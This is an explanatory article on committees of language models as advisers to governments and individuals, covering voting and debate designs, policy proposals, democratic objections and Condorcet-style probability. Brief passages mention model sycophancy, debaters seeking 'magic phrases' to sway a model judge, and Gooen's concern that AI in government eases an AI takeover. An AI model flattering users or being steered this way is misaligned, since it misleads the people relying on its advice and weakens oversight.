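# Committees of language models as advisers to governments and individuals, and the risks of delegating judgement to them

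## What a committee of language models is

A committee of language models is a group of two or more AI programs, or several copies of one, that answer the same question and reach one recommendation through a vote, a discussion or a chair. Each program or copy is a member of the committee. For example, a town council must decide whether to close a bus route that costs more and carries fewer passengers every year. A councillor enters the passenger counts, the yearly subsidy and a map of the stops into a chat window and asks what the town should do.

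The programs are large language models (LLMs, or simply models), like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they respond to requests by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. At the decisive point in the answer about the bus, "close" might have a probability of 55% and "keep" 30%. The rest of the answer builds on whichever word is picked, so the councillor may get the opposite advice by asking again.

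A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks tokens other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the remaining differences mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Even a far smaller difference can occasionally change which token is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

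How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, put each question ten times to 19 model configurations, with answers on a five-point or seven-point scale. A model's most common answer came up in a median of 63% to 84% of its runs, depending on the question. Answers to open questions vary more than answers to factual ones. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran one model eight times over the same scientific paper and scored how alike the answers were, with 1 for a perfect match. Factual questions scored 0.921, and questions that asked for a justification scored 0.551. A model's answers should therefore vary less when a town asks how many people rode the bus last year than when it asks whether it is right to close the route.

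A reader can't tell from a good answer whether the model's next one would contradict it. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of two answers from one Claude model on whether HTTPS, the padlock in a browser's address bar, makes a website safe. Both scored 9 or above for quality, but one said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and also confirms the site's domain, while the other insisted that it guarantees only encryption.

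### From four answers to one text

A committee collects several answers before anyone acts on one of them. A clear example is LLM Council, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, wrote over a weekend to help him read books and released in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which the models "review and rank each other's work" before a "Chairman LLM" produces the final response. According to the technology site VentureBeat, the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, each from a different company.

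In the first stage, the program sends the councillor's question to all four models at once, and none receives the others' answers. Suppose two answers recommend closing the route, a third recommends a minibus that passengers book by phone, and the fourth recommends keeping the route but moving two stops nearer the hospital.

In the second stage, the program removes the models' names, labels the answers A to D and sends them back for review. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's code for written cases of eye disease in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*. At this stage, each member assessed the strengths and weaknesses of all four answers, including its own, and ranked them from best to worst. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar committee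 that scores grant applications. A member must explain what each review does well and badly, then end with the line "FINAL RANKING:" and a bare numbered list, so that ordinary software can pick out the ranking.

In the third stage, the chair model receives the question, the four answers and the four reviews, and writes a single text. Answering the councillor's one question has now taken nine requests to models. Under the grant committee's instructions, the "Chairman" considers the reviews, the rankings and any patterns of agreement or disagreement, then gives one score from 1 to 6. The chair model weighs these as it writes, without a formula. The councillor might therefore read a recommendation that no member made or reviewed: end the evening buses, keep the daytime ones for a year, then count passengers again.

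The chair model can also hide a split by leaving it out of the final text. In the example, the members split two against two on whether any service should survive. A committee shows visible dissent when the user sees a split with at least two members on each side. The chair model is usually a member of the committee. Karpathy's was Gemini, and Misaghi and colleagues chose the member ranked highest on a public leaderboard, so one model wrote an answer, ranked it and then decided how much of it to keep.

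Karpathy, giving only one user's impressions, said the models quite often ranked another model's answer above their own. According to VentureBeat, they consistently praised GPT-5.1 most and rated Claude lowest, whereas Karpathy found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini. A high rank shows that other models favoured an answer, which may or may not be the one the councillor needs.

Some designs drop the ranking. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), one call to a model analyses three candidate answers, and a second call writes the final answer from the question and the analysis, without receiving the candidates. The program saves the analysis before the second call so that a person can inspect it. If the analysis omits an objection raised in a candidate answer, that objection cannot reach the final answer.

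### The main forms

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) sorts committees by who their members are, who reads whose text, and how they reach a single answer. Four forms recur, and designers often combine them, as Karpathy did.

| Form | Models | Instructions | What a member reads | Usual rule of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | One, asked several times | Identical | The question | Commonest answer wins |
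| Mixed models | Several, from different companies | Identical | The question | Commonest answer wins |
| Assigned roles | Often one | Different for each member | The question, often with earlier members' text | A last role writes the recommendation |
| Debate | One or several | Identical, or opposed sides | The question and other members' latest answers | Vote, judge or consensus |

Voting is the simplest rule for combining the members' answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) writes it as $y = V(y_1, \dots, y_N)$, where $y_i$ is the answer of member $i$ and $V$ returns the most frequent answer. The same rule applies whether the members are copies of one model or models from different companies. People mix models in the hope that those with different training will make different mistakes.

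To take a vote, a program must be able to count the answers. Multiple-choice exams already have countable answers, but for the bus route somebody must first write a list of options, and that list can decide the outcome. If the options are "close", "minibus" and "keep", closing wins with two votes to one for each of the others. If they are "some service" and "no service", the same four members tie. Tillmann notes that committees of equals can deadlock in this way unless the designer adds a tie-break, and cites Arrow's impossibility theorem (1950) for the wider point that no rule for combining preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

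A single model can act as a committee in one chat if it is given different instructions for each role. *Using an AI “Council” to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making*, a Duke University blog post largely written by ChatGPT and edited by Toback, proposes an analyst, a skeptic, an evidence checker, an advocate for students or users, an implementation lead and a final synthesizer. Every role must state at least two concerns before the synthesis begins. For the bus route, one role could examine the subsidy figures while another argues for passengers without cars. The roles broaden what the answer covers but add no knowledge that the model lacked, since the same model writes every part.

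In a debate, members revise their answers after seeing those of others. As Choi and colleagues define it, in each round a member receives the question and the previous round's answers from the members it can see, then answers again. The program takes a vote after a fixed number of rounds, so a debate with zero rounds is just a vote. Designers may let every member see every other, restrict each to a few, or route everything through a central model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes debates in which two members argue opposite sides and a third judges, and a "round table" of models from different companies.

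Debate differs from repeated answers in that members interact, which creates problems. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out that repeated answers can be generated in parallel, whereas each round of a debate must wait for the previous one and uses more computing. Members can also converge on a wrong answer under pressure from the others. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of members.

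Designers vary the members' information less than any other part of a committee. Unless someone gives the members separate files or lets them search, they all work from what the councillor typed, whereas human experts usually bring some facts of their own. If the passenger counts come from August, when the schools are shut, all four answers will be based on those counts.

### Advising, deciding and summarising

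The same software can serve three purposes that people often confuse. One is advising, in which a person or machine recommends and someone else decides. Microsoft sells a committee, Model Council, that stays close to this role. *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (Constellation Research, March 2026) describes how a GPT model and a Claude model each write a full research report. A summary then marks where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds, and the user chooses one or combines them.

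A committee can also make decisions. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three models score the transcript of a student's oral exam, read each other's scores under the labels "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and revise or reaffirm their own. A chair model then produces the student's final grade, out of 20. The steps closely resemble Karpathy's.

Summarising public opinion is a different job from recommending a decision. If 600 residents write to the council about the bus, a model's summary should be faithful to their letters, but a sound recommendation may still favour closure even if most of the letters oppose it. Assigned roles blur this distinction. Toback suggests using a committee to interpret a student survey, with a "Student Advocate" to explain what the results may feel like to students. The advocate's text is a model's guess at how students feel. Text from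 a "passenger" role in the bus committee is also a guess, and a councillor who cites it as local opinion has not consulted any passengers.

Advice can become a decision without any change to the software. The councillor may at first follow Toback's rule that a council should "support decisions, not make them", reading all four answers and checking the subsidy against the accounts. A year later, with thirty recommendations to clear before lunch, the same councillor may approve them all unchecked. Judgement is delegated when the adviser's recommendation settles the matter, either because a rule gives it that force or because nobody examines it. The grant committee's score from 1 to 6 is advice if a funder's staff read the application and question the score, but if the funder pays for everything above 4, the chair model's score determines which applications are funded.

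### Two settings

One setting is a government hierarchy, from a town hall up to a national cabinet. The United Arab Emirates' 32 AI advisers to its Cabinet are an example. In the bus case, an officer may write the question, a manager may pass on the chair model's text, and the councillors vote. The passengers live with the result, though they did not choose the adviser or see what anyone asked it, and they may never learn that a model was involved. Accountability protects them. It is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain the decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences. That duty weakens if each person in the chain assumes that another has checked the advice.

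In the other setting, a private person asks a committee about their own money, health, work or family. People already commonly do this with single models. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using these models for financial guidance. The same person writes the question, makes the decision and lives with the result, and usually no colleague reads the advice first.

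The answer then depends heavily on how the question is worded. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, passed them to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. Average wealth at age 60 differed by about 4% to 6% between groups of users, such as those with high and low financial literacy, because their requests drew different advice. The gap is a projection, since nobody has followed such advice for forty years. The people who asked would bear any loss themselves, whereas a badly worded question about a bus service would affect its passengers.

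## The proposals and the arguments for and against them

Proposals for using models in government range from answering legislators' questions to replacing whole offices. Most are about "AI" or "LLMs" in general. Committees appear in proposals meant to avoid relying on a single model.

### From advice to replacement

In *Machine Advisors*, the philosopher Petr Špecián (2024) proposes delegating the least to models. He imagines an assembly of several hundred elected representatives facing a complex problem, such as drafting a new regulation. The representatives consult models instead of human experts, then deliberate and take a majority vote themselves. The aim is for experts to be "kept on tap, not on top", a phrase he borrows from the political theorist Hélène Landemore in a conference abstract, *Democratizing Expertise*.

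Human experts are hard to book, and many struggle to explain their field to outsiders. A model can answer every representative immediately and at the same time, and rephrase its answers as often as they like. Each representative can also question it alone, before hearing what colleagues think. Špecián expects this to make groupthink less likely than after a public hearing, where everyone receives the same testimony and party divisions can harden.

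Špecián doesn't expect neutral advice. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims conflict, so the developer's choice between them shapes the answer. He calls the danger value imposition, meaning that an outsider's values enter the assembly's decision without anyone voting for them. This can happen even when everything the model says is true, if it leaves out some facts. In the bus case, an accurate answer about the cost per passenger could fail to mention the hospital.

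Špecián's remedies include using several models instead of one. Models trained on different data are unlikely to invent the same court ruling, so a ruling that only one of them cites is suspect. Two models can also argue opposite sides, which makes a one-sided answer easier to spot. Špecián also draws on the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's idea that expert bodies should publish dissenting opinions beside their recommendations, so that laypeople can see which assumptions and values divide the experts. He suggests software that puts a question to several models, compares the answers and summarises both the majority view and the dissent. Such software would have to report a disagreement that the chair model in Karpathy's program can leave out of the final text. *KITA AI* (2026), a system in which models deliberate on public policy, likewise reports a failure to agree as a result.

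Some experimental evidence supports using advisers that argue against each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from either two debating models or one consultant model. Debate improved their accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with the consultant. But those claims had right answers, whereas Pamuk's dissents also concern values, for which nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

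In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes letting a model give a verdict on policy claims. He complains that conventional wisdom about many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that experts who point this out are accused of political bias. Models have learned those details too, but usually repeat the conventional wisdom until someone shows them the conflict. Hanson would have two human debaters do this. The debaters and the model each publish a position on a claim in under 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then writes up to 2,000 words citing expert sources, and the model responds with an analysis and a new position. The model's position after three of these rounds is the verdict. If the claim is that closing the bus route would leave the town better off, the model might start with a score of 70 and drop to 40 after a debater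 cites research on missed hospital appointments.

Hanson adds that the participants could agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, and train the model on it. The choice of framework may decide the outcome. Economists usually measure efficiency by what people would pay for a benefit, so passengers with little money count for less. One of Hanson's readers expected debaters to hunt for "magic phrases" that sway the model, and another pointed out that people on all sides already accuse models of bias. The verdict isn't binding, but a council that accepts it without reading the debate has delegated its judgement to the model.

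*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, by Ozzie Gooen, proposes that models should help leaders reason, and should also monitor their communications and flag misconduct. Sensitive actions could require authorisation from both a person and an AI system, which would give the system a veto. Gooen argues that a small number of leaders hold so much power that improving their decisions matters more than informing the public. He says he knows of no other reform likely to make a large difference within 20 years.

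Gooen hopes for "99.99" reliability in avoiding corruption and lies, but doesn't say what the figure measures. If it means that a team of 20 people has a 99.99% chance of getting through a year without a lapse, each person could lapse only about once in 200,000 years on average. Someone must also define a lapse. A reader objected that governments depend on small lies, such as when one leader tells another a harmless untruth during a negotiation, and that a system that exposed the lie could wreck the agreement. Gooen replied that people can choose where to apply such systems, and that he would like to see much less lying anyway.

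He raises three objections himself. The first is that AI in government makes an AI takeover easier, and he answers that the watchers can be limited systems with no executive powers. The second is that the systems would add complexity. He accepts this but thinks they would still make government more predictable, because leaders now act on unchecked biases. The third is that people may trust the tools too much. He replies that developers must be open about the limits, and he leaves it as an empirical question whether the benefits outweigh the harm from overconfidence.

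*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) sketches a committee for this kind of oversight. One member would check a government decision against existing law and earlier decisions. Another would alter the decision's dates, signatories and type to find the smallest change that makes a difference. The committee would review decisions that officials have already written, so officials would still make the decisions.

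Some writers worry more about delay. They warn of a dangerous "AI adoption gap", with governments taking up AI more slowly than companies do. A regulator without good tools can't keep track of companies that have them, and the companies that supply the technology gain power as a result. A government that waits may also automate in a hurry after a crisis, with few staff who understand the systems and little bargaining power over the contract. These writers accept that haste has dangers too, since whoever controls a government's AI systems could steer its decisions. They therefore want governments to hire technical staff, simplify purchasing and test systems early.

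Adoption is slow in places. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 nine outside advisers were still urging the European Commission to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and to run pilots in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year. But a government can catch up by learning to test AI products and automate its records. Slow adoption is a much better argument for those steps than for letting a model recommend which bus routes to close.

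*A Rational Proposal* goes furthest and would replace most low-ranking US federal agencies with models. Pilot projects would begin in towns and states, for example at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driving licences. A model trained on local records and rules would update files, transfer vehicle titles and issue documents, while people would still conduct the driving tests. In the preface, the author likens it to Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 satire that recommends eating the children of the Irish poor, so the essay is hard to read as a plain recommendation. The author still expects many Americans to agree with the proposal, because they dread the DMV and have no time to think about AI doom.

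As a safeguard, the essay proposes that the public could inspect the training data, the software and the weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's output. Inspection would reveal a good deal about how people built the model, but not why it refused a particular driver a licence, since nobody can yet reliably work out the reasons for one decision from billions of numbers. The model would also replace the official it might have advised, so it would be making decisions instead of giving advice.

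### Advisers for individuals

Tools for individuals also differ in how much they take over from the user. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a set of tools called "angels-on-the-shoulder". One prepares the facts before a decision, and another asks questions like a coach. A "guardian angel" runs in the background and warns users who are about to do something they might regret. It takes over more than a briefing does, because the software chooses when to advise the user and about what.

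Some users go beyond taking advice and let a model act for them. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, quotes the finance professor Andrew Lo on letting AI agents make investments independently: "That would be a bad mistake at this time." Lo accepts that human advisers can be very wrong too, and recommends weighing any advice before acting on it.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a trusted, truth-seeking AI adviser for every person and every government. He wants this because of the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors and progress becomes too fast to control. He sets three conditions: people trust their advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods, and different advisers share enough of those methods to trust one another's reasoning. If the danger is real, people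 everywhere would get the same warning and know that everyone else had got it too, which would make it easier to act together. Goldhaber insists that nobody may build this conclusion into the advisers beforehand, because that would destroy the trust.

He also gives six reasons for doubt. Advisers may simply confirm what each user already believes, and nobody may be able to check whether their advice is wise. AI companies could tilt the advice on AI risk in their own favour, and any developer can claim to sell a truthful product. People might gradually lose control of their decisions. Developers may find it quicker to build clever systems than trustworthy ones. The condition of shared methods adds another problem, because advisers that reason alike also make the same mistakes. A billion matching answers may therefore be little better evidence than one.

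The first of these doubts is about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* ranks it as probably the biggest barrier to using models as personal decision assistants, ahead of invented facts. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worries more that whoever controls the adviser could use it to manipulate people with less power. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that the proposed design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties, but Queloz's objection is about people who wouldn't honour it. A committee drawn from several companies would be harder for any one company to steer, unless it also supplied the chair model.

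Qureshi (2025) argues in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that decision tools should be built sooner. Advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so decisions that once took years might have to be made in months. Some of the tools, such as fact checkers and forecasting systems, would help people find out what is true. Others would help them cooperate, for example by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation to find a deal both sides would accept.

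Companies may build such tools anyway, but Qureshi thinks they could arrive too late, and that markets reward financial forecasting more than they reward help with ethical questions. The work might also speed up the development of dangerous AI, though only slightly, given the billions already being spent on AI. To the objection that people could use the tools to do harm, Qureshi replies that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, and that malice is rare. Qureshi concludes only that a few hundred more people should work on the tools, and 80,000 Hours rates this work "sometimes recommended".

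### The shared argument

Together, the proposals to give expert advice to everyone rest on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Good decisions need expert advice.
2. Experts are scarce and expensive.
3. A committee of models does what a committee of experts does.
4. So everyone can have expert advice, in private life and at every level of government.

Many good decisions need expert advice, but bad decisions often have causes other than a lack of it. Qureshi's own examples include institutions whose leaders ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. One of Gooen's readers similarly argued that organisations rarely adopt even easy habits, such as putting probabilities on their forecasts, because the people at the top have little incentive to. Gooen agreed that change would need outside pressure. Expertise also covers only part of most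 decisions. A transport economist can estimate how many patients would miss appointments without the bus, but the town must decide what it is willing to pay to prevent that.

Cheap advice from language models would help small towns and households most, because experts are scarcest far from national capitals. Špecián notes that few countries have world-class experts in every field, and that the shortage hurts poorer countries most. Still, a national government can usually find people. Canada, for example, appointed 13 advisers on AI from public and private life, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Sanja Fidler (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). Households face a shortage too. Roberts (2026) reports in *Should you trust AI to manage your money?* that 110,000 American financial advisers are expected to retire by 2034.

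Governments that can't afford experts are also the least able to check a model's advice. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tests models on Romanian bills, treats the politician as an employer and the model as an employee. The politician can't see everything behind the model's analysis, its training may have given it a political slant, and the politician must choose between rival models without knowing which is good. A town that can't afford a transport economist will struggle to tell whether the model's transport economics is sound, so it may still need one to check the advice.

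### What a committee of experts does

Committees of human experts pool knowledge, cancel out some of their members' errors, represent interests, give public reasons and take responsibility.

Models pool published knowledge well. As Špecián points out, their training covers more fields than any person could master, so even a single model can connect a bus subsidy to research on health and employment. But they lack knowledge that nobody has written down. A retired bus driver on a human committee, for example, may know that the August passenger counts miss the schoolchildren.

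A committee cancels out its members' errors only if they make different ones. Human experts sometimes make the same errors, since many share a training and feel pressure to agree with their peers. Language models may also share errors, because they have learned from much of the same text. A committee of models can still cancel out errors in principle, but how well it does so depends on the models' error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same questions.

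A committee of language models can supply arguments more easily than it can represent people's interests. In *OmouAI* (2026), a person discusses a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates, and the software scores the arguments. *KITA AI* gives each member a demographic identity and an ethical framework. Such members can supply arguments that a council would have missed, but the people they simulate, such as bus passengers, did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. A trade union, by contrast, chooses its delegate and can replace her, and she can bargain or refuse to sign.

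Models write reasons fluently, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. When a reader objected that nobody can question a black box, Gooen replied that humans are often black boxes too. People do make up reasons after they decide, but a council can call an expert back a month later, compare her two accounts and hold her to them. A model may give the opposite advice the second time, with equally fluent reasons. A committee of models helps somewhat, because its software can save every answer and review for others to inspect.

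A model cannot take responsibility for its advice. An expert who signs a bad report may lose her reputation or her post, but a model has neither, so legal responsibility has to fall on a person or company instead. Human advisers bear only part of the responsibility, since, as Špecián notes, elected representatives remain politically responsible whoever advised them. Even so, that part gives an expert a reason to check her work before she signs. A council that replaces its expert committee with models may get equally good briefing papers, but it loses the experts who sign them and answer for them.

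Even if the papers were as good as an expert's, giving them to everyone at every level would weaken the checks between levels. If the officer, the manager and the councillors in the bus case all ask the same committee, the manager and the councillors are checking the officer's advice against the source it came from. The argument also assumes that the advice is still cheap when the time people spend checking it is counted, which only field trials can measure.

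### Democracy and the restraint of leaders

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object that parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from the decisions they produce. When residents argue about the bus and their councillors then vote in public, the losing side can see that it was heard and that every vote counted equally. A model that predicted the same result from data about the residents would not give the losing side that assurance. Lazar and Manuali would keep models out of formal democratic decisions. They think models are better used in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold their leaders to account.

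Much of this objection doesn't apply to Špecián's assembly, where only people deliberate and vote. The remaining disagreement is about where people should consult models. Špecián includes them in the formal procedure, while Lazar and Manuali's view supports a resident using one at home to question what the council did. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object more strongly to the whole approach. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, they discuss the European Union's citizens' assemblies and the Habermas Machine, a system that uses models to help groups find common ground, and argue that treating AI as the solution damages deliberation.

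Another objection is that models might replace officials who can now restrain leaders. A reader of Gooen's essay argued that leaders need thousands of officials to carry out their policies and tell them what is going on, and that some terrible ideas never get far because officials can delay, leak or refuse. Gooen answered that small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones, and that start-ups tend to get worse as they grow. The reader replied that successful start-ups have survived harsh selection for good decisions, whereas governments rely on inherited checks and balances. Gooen said that he wanted to add AI to existing institutions without dismantling them, and could imagine more people working in government.

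His answer works better for advice than for automation. A leader with a model committee depends less on officials for information but still needs them to carry out orders. Under *A Rational Proposal*, the leader would need neither their knowledge nor their consent. The reader's argument relies on officials being able to block a terrible idea, but they could block a good one too.

In another exchange under the essay, a commenter warned that a corrupt government could train a model to favour one outcome and present it as a fair algorithm, and that nobody would find the bias in its weights. Gooen agreed that this could happen, but replied that the answer to bad technology is often good technology. He added that models could write ordinary software to a formal specification instead of handling the key tasks themselves. The commenter also argued that many people now share the work of deciding,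 so one flawed official does limited damage, whereas a flawed model affects every case it handles. This objection is harder to answer, though using models from several companies would restore some of that protection, provided they don't share the flaw.

Špecián answers broadly that democracies already cope with bad human advisers, since experts also misremember facts, hide their uncertainty and push their own values. In deliberation, representatives must justify their claims, so a colleague can challenge an invented figure or a hidden value judgement. Voting then cancels many of the remaining errors, as long as they are random and differ between representatives. But if 200 of 300 representatives consult the same model and it leaves out the hospital, the omission can influence 200 votes in the same direction. Deliberation can still catch the omission if someone in the room knows about the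 hospital from another source.

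## What probability theory says about committees

When the same omission sways 200 representatives, their votes are equivalent to far fewer than 200 independent judgements. Probability theory can estimate how many, and the same calculation applies to a committee of language models that tend to be wrong on the same questions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem showing how a majority vote can be more likely to be right than any single voter. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that every committee member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no hint about the others. Under these assumptions, a committee with an odd number of members becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and its chance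 of being right approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up correct.

Suppose the town council asks whether closing the bus route would make more than 50 patients a year miss hospital appointments. Nine models answer yes or no, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least five members are:

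$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.7^{j}\,0.3^{9-j} \approx 0.90$$

The chance that exactly five members are right is 17.2%. It is 26.7% for six, the same for seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for all nine. These add up to a chance of just over 90% that the majority is right. A committee of three would be right 78% of the time, and a committee of 21 would be right 97% of the time.

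The theorem also implies that if each member is wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member. For example, if each of nine members is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

A committee can also do worse than its best member when the members differ in ability. If a model that is right 90% of the time is joined by two that are right 60% of the time, the committee is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the better one. If the council knew which model was best, it would do better to ask that model alone.

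The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christian List and Robert Goodin's version of Condorcet's jury theorem for more than two options, such as "close", "minibus" and "keep", where the most common answer wins. Each member only needs to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With three options, a member who is right 40% of the time meets this condition if they choose each wrong option 30% of the time.

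### When members make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption that fails most often, and it can fail even when members can't read each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes that don't influence each other are still correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. The councillor's four models, for example, share the August passenger counts and much of their training text.

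One way to keep the theorem is to assume that members are independent only once their shared causes are held fixed. Given the August counts, whatever still varies between members may well be independent. But if the counts are misleading, most members will probably be wrong, and adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. If members tend to be right on most questions but wrong on the 15% where the shared evidence misleads them, even an enormous committee is right only 85% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

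The same problem arises when one model answers a question repeatedly. With fixed settings, the runs can be treated as independent, each with the same chance of being wrong, but that chance varies from question to question. If the model gives the wrong answer in 80% of runs on the hospital question, the majority of 101 runs will almost certainly be wrong, so agreement among the runs shows only that the model is consistent.

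Error correlation, written ρ, runs from 0 for members whose errors are independent to 1 for members who are wrong on exactly the same questions. If two members are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions. At ρ = 0.44, both are wrong on about 18%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.440 when nine models chose the better of two answers.

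Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Score each member 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose the scores have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The average of $K$ correlated scores has the larger variance $\sigma^2(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$, because each member's errors partly repeat the others'. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members whose average would be just as steady:

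$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

For nine members at ρ = 0.44, this is 9/4.52, or about 2. As the committee grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, which here is about 2.3, so a thousand members would still be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often the majority is right, because different patterns of error can have the same average correlation. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example in which correlation helps slightly. All three members of a committee are right on half the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and all three are wrong on the remaining 20%. Each member is right 70% of the time and the errors are strongly correlated, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for independent members. Calculating the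 majority's accuracy from the correlation therefore requires an assumption about how the errors arise.

In a simple model, all nine members share one answer with probability 0.44, as if they had copied it from the same source, and otherwise answer independently. This gives every pair a correlation of 0.44. The shared answer is right 70% of the time and the independent majority 90%, so the committee is right with probability

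$$0.44 \times 0.70 + 0.56 \times 0.90 \approx 0.81$$

Adding members can raise only the second part. Even if the independent majority were always right, the total would be 0.308 + 0.56, or about 87%. On the remaining 13% of questions, all members share the same wrong answer.

Unanimity also becomes less reassuring. The probability that three members are all wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%, if they are independent, but 0.44 × 0.30 + 0.56 × 0.027, or about 15%, in the sharing model. Nine independent members who agree are right 99.95% of the time, whereas nine who agree in the sharing model are right only about 71% of the time, barely more often than one member alone, because nearly all of their agreement comes from sharing. The model exaggerates how little unanimity adds, since real members also agree when a question is easy. Kohli's nine judges were right much more often when unanimous than when split.

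Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a more gradual model. Each member's leaning on a question is part shared and part its own, and the member is right if the sum falls on the correct side of a line. The private parts cancel out as the committee grows, but the shared part doesn't. If a member is right with probability $p$ and the leanings have correlation $\rho$, the error of an infinitely large committee is

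$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. For members that are wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between leanings, the error never falls below about 14%. (This correlation is between hidden leanings, so it is not directly comparable with Kohli's 0.44, which is between errors.) Across most of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families, the floor for such members would lie between about 4% and 18%.

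Members who share their evidence in a debate may each become more accurate, but their errors also become more alike. If a debate makes all nine members always agree, the committee is only as accurate as one member after the debate. Such a debate beats a vote without debate only if it raises each member's accuracy from 70% to more than 90%, if their errors were independent before the debate, or to more than 81% in the sharing model.

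### What the user sees

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that the majority is right, but a councillor can see only how the members voted. Sasahara and colleagues ask how often visible dissent will occur in a committee of independent, equally accurate members. They count dissent as visible only when there are at least two members on each side, because a lone dissenting vote could be one member's slip.

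Let $K$ be the number of members, $p$ the chance that each is right and $q = 1-p$ the chance that it is wrong. The user sees no such split in only four cases: nobody is right, one member is right, all but one are right, or everyone is right. Subtracting their probabilities from 1 gives the chance of visible dissent in a committee of four or more:

$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

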